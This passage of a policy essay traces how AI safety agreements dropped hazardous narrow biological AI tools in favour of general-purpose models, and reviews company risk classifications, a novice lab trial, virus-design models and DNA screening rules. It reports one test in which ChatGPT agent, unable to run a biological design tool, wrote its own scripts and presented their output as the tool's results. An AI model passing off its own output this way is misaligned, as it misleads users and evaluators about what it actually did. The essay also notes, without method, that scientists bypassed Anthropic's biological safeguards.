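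The exclusion affected biology less than it appears to, because Bengio and colleagues also broadened the definition of general-purpose AI. In the interim edition, they counted a model as general-purpose if it could perform a wide variety of tasks within a single field, "like structural biology". Their example was AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2. They argued that models which predict how proteins fold, generate useful new proteins and do a range of related tasks met this definition.

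In October 2023, British officials called AlphaFold narrow AI. Seven months later, an international group of experts put its successor, AlphaFold 3, in the same broad category as GPT-4. AlphaFold 3 was a new model, but the classification changed mostly because the two groups defined the categories differently.

Bengio and colleagues limited the interim edition to general-purpose AI "at least as capable as" the most advanced systems, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. AlphaFold 3 is far better than any of these at predicting the shapes of molecules but useless at nearly everything else, so it is hard to judge whether it is as capable as they are. In the January 2025 edition, they listed AlphaFold 3 as an example, between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not explain how they had ranked it, but they now clearly meant to include it.

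The choice of definition matters a good deal for the tools that worried people in 2023:

- A protein model that biologists use for many different tasks counts as general-purpose for Bengio and colleagues, but British officials might have called it narrow.
- A language model that somebody has fine-tuned only to design viruses also counts, because a general-purpose model keeps that status after a developer adapts it to narrower work.
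- A small model trained from scratch to predict one thing, such as whether a mutation helps a virus escape immunity, is narrow under either approach. The British would have included it in the summit's scope if it was dangerous, but Bengio and colleagues excluded it.

Their report therefore still covered many of the biological models that the British wording had been aimed at, but it left out the rule that a dangerous system was in scope however specialised it was.

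The later edition may have a narrower definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, more than 100 experts limited their scope to AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks "across different contexts". AlphaFold 3 can perform several tasks, but all of them are in molecular biology, which may not count as more than one context. The experts still discuss biological AI tools in the section on biological and chemical attacks, so they do not seem to have meant the phrase to exclude them.

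The experts described their focus as "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities, and supported it by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The full sentence in the Declaration also includes "relevant specific narrow AI", but the experts left that part out, probably for brevity. Someone who knew the Declaration only from this passage would not learn that the countries had mentioned narrow systems. For broader concerns, the experts pointed to other assessments, including one by a new scientific panel at the United Nations.

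### After Seoul

The Paris summit in February 2025 moved attention away from dangerous models of every kind. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the rhetoric there emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, and thought this raised questions about the future of the Seoul commitments. This shift was separate from the exclusion of narrow AI, which came at Seoul, when governments and companies settled which dangerous systems to worry about. The Seoul commitments kept their definition despite the change in tone at Paris.

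In the same month, on 14 February, Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute. Hazardous narrow systems fit the new name at least as well as the old one, because Britain's concern about them had always been misuse rather than loss of control. But the name does not show whether the institute would test narrow systems such as protein-design models.

The countries did not revise the Bletchley Declaration to match the later texts, so its clause on narrow AI remained. New Zealand accepted that clause when it joined the declaration in October 2024, five months after the companies' commitments at Seoul had left narrow AI out.

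| Date | Document | Wording | Status of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2023 | UK government, introduction to the summit | "in some cases specific narrow AI" | In scope if dangerous |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "relevant specific narrow AI" | Recognised as a source of risk |
| 2 November 2023 | UK government, agreement on the scientific report | "frontier AI" | Not mentioned |
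| November 2023 | UK government, founding paper of the AI Safety Institute | "if the narrow system has high potential for harm" | In scope if harmful |
| 6 February 2024 | UK government, consultation response | "Highly capable narrow AI" | A named category, with new duties postponed |
| 9 February 2024 | AI Safety Institute, approach to evaluations | "highly capable narrow AI models" | In scope if harmful |
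| May 2024 | Interim scientific report | "does not address risks from 'narrow AI'" | Excluded, but broad biological models count as general-purpose |
| 21 May 2024 | UK and Republic of Korea governments, companies' commitments | "frontier AI models or systems only" | Excluded |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and statement of intent | "frontier AI", without a definition | Not mentioned |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | "current and frontier AI models or systems" | Not mentioned |
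| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report* | "does not address risks from 'narrow AI'" | Excluded, but AlphaFold 3 counts as general-purpose |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "a wide variety of tasks across different contexts" | Outside the stated scope, though the experts discuss biological tools |

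## Why did attention move to general-purpose models?

The British and South Korean governments did not say why they left narrow AI out of the commitments that companies accepted at Seoul in May 2024, and few people seem to have noticed the omission. Schuett and colleagues, writing that summer about how to regulate frontier AI, called the Seoul definition a "minor variation" of the one Britain had used for its own summit. That description fits the definition itself, but dropping the clause on narrow systems was not a minor change.

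Four explanations are plausible. General-purpose models may have become dangerous enough to take up all the attention. They were also easier to define in law, and they came from the few large companies that governments were already dealing with. Finally, politicians were turning from safety towards security and growth. Lawmakers' need for a usable definition and governments' dealings with the large companies both predate Seoul, so either could have caused the change. The companies' most serious warnings about their own models came later, as did most of the political shift, so these better explain why nobody brought narrow systems back into scope.

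### General models became more dangerous

Britain had included narrow systems partly because it could not tell whether the riskiest future AI would be narrow or general. If general models turned out to be riskier, there would be less reason to cover narrow ones too.

Some evidence pointed to the risks of general-purpose models before Seoul, such as the British institute's finding that language models had become much better at microbiology questions. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet put a model in a category that called for special protection against weapons-making. Anthropic did so a year later with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports tests that included trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached ASL-3, its level for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse,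 and released it with the safeguards for that level.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as "High" for biological risk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), High meant a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but chose the classification as a precaution because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and it thought several small improvements together could push a model over it.

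Outside specialists from Signature Science, which works on national security, tested the agent and found that it could summarise published work on novel threats but gave no significant help in designing a dangerous new one. SecureBio, another outside tester, set it a task that required a biological design tool. The agent failed to install or run the tool, wrote its own scripts instead, and presented their output as the tool's results. In 2023 the British had worried about general AI using narrow AI in this way, but the combination did not work in this test.

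Seven other experts thought the agent would especially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. So the people who would gain most were not the novices in OpenAI's definition.

The companies have since applied such classifications to more ordinary products. In August 2026, OpenAI treated the updated models for everyday ChatGPT conversations as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) assumes that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, could substantially help a person with only basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It assumes the same of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model that it does not consider to be at the frontier. The British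 scope of 2023 would have excluded a model like Haiku because it is a foundation model below the frontier.

Anthropic describes its approach as conservative. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to approved users, it wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold for known weapons.

Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, is closer to what people feared from biological design tools, and the company concluded that Opus 5.5 did not cross it. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users from outside the field missed. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. It explains that the threshold is about whether a model could replace the extremely specialised experts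 whom even a well-resourced team would need. It found that the assessment depended on labour-intensive evaluations that outsiders would find hard to repeat.

General models are nevertheless starting to do some of what design tools do. Anthropic tested Claude on designing new proteins from a list of requirements, such as a plain-language description of what the protein should do. Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0%, compared with 20.2% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. The scoring takes into account how likely a design is to fold into a stable structure and how much it differs from existing proteins. Sandbrink thought in 2023 that language models might one day become the best design tools. But Anthropic's summary compares Claude only with other Claude models, so it is not evidence that a biologist could now do without a specialised program such as RFdiffusion.

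OpenAI's classification has gone furthest in cybersecurity. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding each step:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them;
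- plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

In one expert assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer itself. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model's release two days later, describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

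The case for concentrating on general models is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, where a government that watched only those models would still have been watching one whose developer considered it critically dangerous. The case is weaker in biology, the field from which Britain had taken its example of a hazardous narrow system.

### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

The companies made all these classifications of their own products, and high scores on biology questions do not establish that a beginner can make anything with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners directly. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells.

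The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group could use the internet, with chatbots blocked. The other could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, participants had to work out the procedures themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They received training in safety and using language models, but not in the laboratory techniques.

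Four of the 77 people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong when participants tried to assemble DNA.

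This is weaker evidence against the danger than it looks, because with only nine successes in all, the trial could not reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had designed it assuming success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, and later calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also tended to get further through each procedure, even if they did not finish.

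The trial tested models from mid-2025, including Opus 4, so its results are directly relevant to Anthropic's decision that year. They suggest that Anthropic acted cautiously well before any large effect on novices had been demonstrated. The results are much weaker evidence about Opus 5.5 or Astra, and no comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models is known. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and mentioned newer systems built specifically for biology, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. They tested only novices, so the trial cannot show what a trained virologist could do with a chatbot or a design tool.

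Even if the companies are right about their models, the growing danger of general models does not fully explain why narrow systems were dropped. A virus-design tool is no safer because a chatbot can help a novice make a known pathogen, and it could be more dangerous if the chatbot runs it for people who could not do so themselves. The growing danger of general models was a good reason to spend more time testing them, and a small institute might have had to neglect something else. But governments could have tested chatbots first without removing narrow systems from an agreement.

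### General models were easier to define in law

Three months before the Seoul summit, British officials gave a legal reason for their priorities, writing that the developers of general-purpose models had the least clear responsibilities under existing law. European negotiators had agreed on a separate category for such models in December 2023. Both events came early enough that they could have influenced the Seoul wording.

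The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That definition was hard to apply, so in July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a simpler test. A model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission gave models for playing chess and modelling the weather as examples that do not count, however much computing they used. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The 10^23 figure matches the old American threshold for biological models, and the protein design model ESM3 exceeds it, at 10^24. But ESM3 does not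 generate language, images or video, so it would normally fall outside the European rules for general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers fewer models. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk still includes a frontier model giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon, but a start-up whose small, specialised program gave the same help would have no duties under the law.

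These tests are practical because a company knows how much computing it has used, what its revenue is and whether its model writes text. It can usually tell whether the law applies without first finding out whether the model is dangerous. Applying the British category of "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities" required finding that out first.

This explanation is the best documented of the four, because the tests are in the legal texts and British officials publicly gave a related reason. It still requires some inference, because European and Californian lawmakers are not known to have rejected a category for biological models as unworkable.

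The American executive order is the main counter-example, because it set a clear compute threshold for biological models. Lawmakers could likewise have written a simple rule for biology, but the threshold was a poor guide to which models were dangerous, and a simple rule that identified those would have been much harder to write.

### Governments negotiated with the large companies

The attendance lists are good evidence that governments dealt mainly with companies that build general models. None of the sixteen developers that first accepted the Seoul commitments was a university. The pattern had begun in Washington a year earlier. Schuett and colleagues recount that several developers made voluntary commitments in 2023 after hearings in Congress and a White House meeting with company heads.

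Governments have continued to work with commercial developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American institute in its current form, which is to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with private developers and tests "commercial" systems. As of February 2026, Britain's institute also had agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. An academic group that gives away a protein-design program has no commercial system to offer for testing, and it doesn't need a government point of contact to publish its program.

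It is also much easier to get a promise from 16 companies than from the developers of more than a thousand biological tools in dozens of countries. The protein designers had made their own commitments two months before the Seoul summit, but they did so as individual scientists, and no organisation could have signed for all of them.

The companies also influence what evidence exists. The Frontier Model Forum, the big developers' industry body, helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on its advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design, and the results did not favour their products, so there is little reason to suspect bias. But this was a large, careful trial of chatbots, and nobody has run a comparable one on design tools.

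None of this proves that the guest list caused the change in wording. Google is a difficult case for the theory, because it accepted the Seoul commitments and its DeepMind laboratory had built AlphaFold. Governments could have asked Google to include its biological models without inviting any academics. They may have thought AlphaFold was too beneficial to treat as a hazard, or they may never have considered the question, which no one is on public record as raising.

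### Politicians turned to security and growth

Most of the evidence for a political shift dates from 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department announced the American change in June and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) read the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation" and found the announcement somewhat contradictory, because it promised that the centre would uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators.

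The shift towards security is well documented, but it came too late to explain the focus on general-purpose models at the Seoul summit. Nor was it an obvious reason to exclude narrow systems, since British ministers gave chemical and biological weapons as an example of what the renamed AI Security Institute would work on.

Growth is a better explanation for why nobody restored the narrow category afterwards. A government that wants fewer rules is unlikely to extend existing ones to a new class of developers, particularly when most of them make tools for medicine. President Trump had already ended the American reporting threshold for biological models. NIST now says CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which would make it awkward for American officials to propose a wider scope abroad.

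The American institute, CAISI, is still to cover biology as part of its focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" is a stricter standard than Britain's in 2023, when a narrow system needed only "potentially" dangerous capabilities. A chatbot can meet the stricter standard because companies and governments constantly test chatbots and publish some of the results, whereas even a dangerous design tool cannot meet it if nobody has tested the tool.

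## What have specialised biological models done since, and who oversees them?

Scientists have learned much about specialised biological models since 2023, mostly by using them for research rather than by testing them for danger. In October of that year, British officials wrote that design tools could already generate new proteins with single, simple functions. Less than two years later, researchers had used such models to write the complete genomes of working viruses.

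### From single proteins to working viruses

Researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that this was the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome.

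*Science* published the study on 6 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, but the result was already public in 2025. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025), a survey of the field as of that September, mentions the 16 viruses and says several were more infectious than their natural templates.

ESM3, the large protein model from EvolutionaryScale, works on single proteins. Its developers used it to design a fluorescent protein very different from any known in nature. A virus is harder to design because its genome has to let it enter a cell, copy itself and get out. Sandbrink had expected design tools to move beyond single functions, and the bacteriophage study is a clear step in that direction.

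Designing a virus that harms people would be a much larger step. The National Academies judged in 2025 that biological AI models had only a limited ability to model and predict pathogenesis, which is how an infection causes disease. Designing such a virus would require that ability, and the bacteriophage study did not test it. Researchers can see in a dish whether a virus has killed bacteria, but a virus's effect on a person depends on the immune system and much else. Data on harmful agents is also scarce and expensive to produce, as Peppin and colleagues found.

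The 16 viruses are also weak evidence of how reliable the models are, since they are only the designs that worked. NTI later reviewed the field for spring 2026 and found "steady, incremental progress" in AI-enabled biological tools, including further improvement in protein design.

*Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, calls the result a "powerful warning sign" but notes that the viruses do not infect humans. Specialised models have done something in biology that would have seemed remote in 2023, which supports the British decision to name them. The support would be stronger if anyone had shown that the same methods work for a virus that infects people, but few biologists would be willing to test this.

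### How many tools are worrying?

To find out which tools deserved concern, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 state-of-the-art ones in detail, chosen from the 1,107 they found. Zakaria, who presented their Global Risk Index in January 2026, described design tools as "a different threat surface" from LLMs.

Other publications have repeated the percentages from this work, and readers can easily lose track of what each is a percentage of. The table combines figures from *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

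| Finding | Percentage | Out of | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one open-source component | 82.5% | The 57 tools assessed in detail | 47 |
| High potential for misuse | 23% | The same 57 tools | 13 |
| Fully open source | 61.5% | The 13 tools with high potential for misuse | 8 |
| Any form of safeguard | 3% | 375 tools in a separate study | About 11 |

So the most alarming figure, that 61.5% of the dangerous tools are fully open, refers to about eight of the 13 programs. The rating depended on how accessible a tool was as well as what it could do, so open tools were more likely to be among the 13. The figure is therefore poor evidence that developers are especially careless with dangerous tools.

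An agency that began with the most advanced tools could start from a short list of thirteen, without first sorting through all the others. The list would not be complete, because the analysts did not examine the other 1,050 tools in the same detail, and a less advanced tool could still be hazardous. It would also go out of date quickly. RAND has followed the index with a *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, but as a research organisation it cannot require developers to act on a bad rating.

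The 3% figure for safeguards is probably less bad than it sounds, because most biological tools are harmless and do not need any. It does not measure how many of the hazardous tools have safeguards. But it suggests that developers rarely think of safeguards as part of their job.

Some developers restrict access to their tools. Google DeepMind, for example, offers its protein-design tool AlphaProteo only to selected researchers. NTI's framework for managed access would help other developers do something similar by setting risk levels for tools and checks on who uses them, but it comes too late for the eight tools that are already fully open.

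### Can general models operate the specialised ones?

Britain included narrow systems in 2023 partly because general AI might use them as tools. People have since begun to combine the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that several research groups had built AI agents for science that could review literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse data. It judged that the best "co-scientists" could meaningfully support top human scientists, and had rediscovered findings not yet published.

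A general model can also direct laboratory equipment. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction compositions over six rounds of experiments, Hindustan Times reported. The cost of the reaction ingredients for a standard test protein fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram of protein. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

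This was impressive engineering, but the task was to find a cheaper way to make a known protein, so it is not evidence that a chatbot can use a specialised model to design something new. SecureBio came closest to testing the British worry in 2025, when ChatGPT agent failed to run a biological design tool. That failure is reassuring only about the models of the time, because installing a program and giving it the right input is mostly a software problem, and general models have since become much better at software.

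The companies that build general models now take seriously the combination of those models with specialised biological tools. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, published a brief on it in July 2026, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The Forum wrote that specialised biological tools were driving much of the progress in biotechnology, and gave the example of a foundation model that had proposed a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave, which pointed to a possible route to treatment. The Forum's 2023 definition of frontier models had left such tools out.

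The British expectation therefore looks sound as a forecast of how people would use AI, but there is still little evidence that the combination makes biological weapons easier to develop. It matters for policy because a company can deal with part of the problem itself. If its chatbot refuses to operate a tool for a harmful purpose, a beginner who depends on the chatbot gets no further. An expert who can run the tool without the chatbot would be affected only by checks on the tool, its data or the finished DNA.

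### American rules for synthetic DNA

Governments have put most of their effort into checks on DNA. In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its first framework for companies that make DNA and RNA to order, as Biden's executive order on AI had required. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was meant to "encourage" those companies to screen their orders and customers.

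Trump revoked Biden's order but kept the idea of screening nucleic acid synthesis. On 5 May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework, according to Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, points out that the administration's AI Action Plan of the same year also described screening as a critical safeguard.

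OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. The White House finally issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it will come fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers.
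- A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a system that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.
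- NIST must write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them.

A recipient that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026), relaying comments from *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

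The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only recipients of federal research money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may buy from any supplier. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but shared this concern, and hoped that companies would extend their checks to all buyers.

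The policy also has practical problems. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies to new benchtop machines but not to the many already in use. The White House encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace old machines but does not require it. NIST has to do a great deal in less than a year, and its duties depend on funding it may not get. A later president could also change the policy.

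Congress could close the main gap. On 29 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and apply the merged bill to every supplier. In June, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). California legislators have proposed similar duties within the state in Assembly Bill 1864, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

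Much of the nucleic acid synthesis industry supports binding rules. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) counts this support among the main reasons for the political momentum behind screening, along with bipartisan agreement that screening matters for national security. Responsible companies have a commercial reason to want rules, because they pay for checks that less careful competitors skip. Hopkins also warns that an industry so involved in writing its own rules might end up controlling them. The makers of biological design tools have no similar reason to ask for regulation, since most of them give their tools away and lose no sales to careless rivals.

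Screening also needs constant maintenance. Sandbrink had worried in 2023 that it could miss designs unlike anything on its lists, and a study in *Science* in October 2025 found some evidence for this. In computer tests, screening software failed to flag some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had distributed a fix before the paper came out. But the fix relied on researchers finding the weakness first and telling the companies. NTI wants NIST to have explicit authority to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences, so that finding the next weakness does not depend on academic research.

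### Britain and Europe

In the summer of 2026, Britain had only voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA. The science department, DSIT, published it in 2024 as *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. DSIT says the guidance helps address deliberate or accidental misuse of synthetic DNA while supporting legitimate work.

Ministers were considering a stronger measure. The Straits Times reported in *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, citing people familiar with the discussions, that one option was to amend existing laws to make suppliers verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying requests to the authorities. Such a law would have limited effect on its own, because a customer turned away by a British company could try one abroad.

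Screening practice is uneven in the European Union. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares three ways of improving it: voluntary guidance, conditions attached to EU research funding and procurement, and mandatory EU-wide regulation. Voluntary guidance resembles the British approach of 2024, and the funding and procurement conditions resemble the American policy of November 2026.

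Hopkins thought that American rules might spread without a treaty. If foreign suppliers had to screen their orders to sell in the United States, many would, and once they had a screening system they might use it for all their customers. The new policy gives them some reason to screen, because American universities spend a lot of federal money on DNA. The incentive would be much stronger if Congress extended the duty to the whole American market, but it would still not affect suppliers with no American customers.

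Britain's largest new commitment is the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit research organisation that the government announced on 24 October 2026 with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more in computing, credits for using their models, access and technical support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

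Basecamp Research, a British company, will also provide the lab with its specialised biological models and expertise, and Google DeepMind will consider offering its science models. The lab's staff should therefore come to understand these tools well. But the Cabinet Office did not describe any power to inspect them, or any plan to test other people's tools for danger. It expects the lab to help the medicines regulator prepare to regulate AI-designed medicines, which concerns a design tool's output and not the tool itself.

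### Controlling the data

Evo's developers tried to keep the model from learning about dangerous organisms by leaving certain viruses out of its training data. Other scientists soon added some of those viruses back.

The bacteriophage study illustrates a different difficulty, which is that making a model useless for designing any virus would also mean giving up a possible medical benefit. The developers had left some viruses out of the training data, but not those that infect bacteria, and the researchers went on to design viruses of that kind. Nobody did anything wrong, since such viruses may become treatments for infections. The study was not designed to measure how much of the skill a model acquires from harmless viruses carries over to harmful ones, which is what matters for safety.

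Anyone can retrain an open model on data its developers left out, so leaving out the most sensitive measurements would offer more lasting protection if access to them were also restricted. British ministers were thinking along these lines in August 2026, when The Straits Times reported that they were considering whether, and how far, to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions with large collections of genome data.

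American legislators have been more interested in making biological data easier to use than in restricting it. One Senate bill, S. 4069, would have NIST set standards to ensure that certain biological datasets are "ready for use" in AI models. A government could in principle promote most biological data and restrict a small part, because most of it has nothing to do with pathogens. It would first have to decide which part to restrict, and vaccine researchers would often need the same data that security officials wanted to withhold.

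### Who has to check the models?

Hardly anyone in the United States oversees specialised biological models. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated on 16 November, notes that the new screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, "not necessarily" on the developers of biological design tools. The country has no single law on biosafety and biosecurity. The only federal rules in this area with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which cover a specific list of agents and toxins.

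A second policy, also under Executive Order 14292, is more relevant to the models. In July 2026, the White House published rules on high-risk life sciences research. They apply when scientists plan to create or modify a biological agent in a way that counts as dangerous gain of function, which roughly means making it more harmful. The rules still apply if the plan came from a computer, including an AI model.

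But the July policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing software that could design new biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern" such as certain foreign countries. A university group can therefore train a virus-design model and publish it without breaking the policy. The policy may apply to somebody else who wants to build one of the model's designs in a laboratory.

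There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. Most designs made on a computer never work, and supervising a few laboratories that handle dangerous agents is much easier than supervising everyone who writes biological software. It also protects academic freedom. But this approach depends on whoever downloads the model following the rules. A federally funded scientist has reason to follow them, because they could lose their grant and career, but someone who intends to cause harm will not ask for approval.

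Proposals for new duties have mostly concerned general models. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that governments require frontier developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Biological weapons were one of its four categories of risk. It also recommended other ways for society to prepare for biological and cyber threats, but the duty to test would fall on frontier developers, so an academic group with a small protein model would presumably not have to test it.

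A company that runs its own model can detect some misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards, including controls meant to block users from certain regions. It did not claim that they intended harm. The developer of a downloadable design tool would normally not learn that someone had bypassed its safeguards.

RAND's specialists argue that no single safeguard is enough and recommend several layers: restricting access to AI, screening the materials an attacker would need, detecting misuse, and deterring or responding to attacks. A developer that openly publishes a design tool gives up control over access and most of its ability to detect misuse, so protection depends heavily on screening. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccines, hospitals and other pandemic preparations,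 which would be useful whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.
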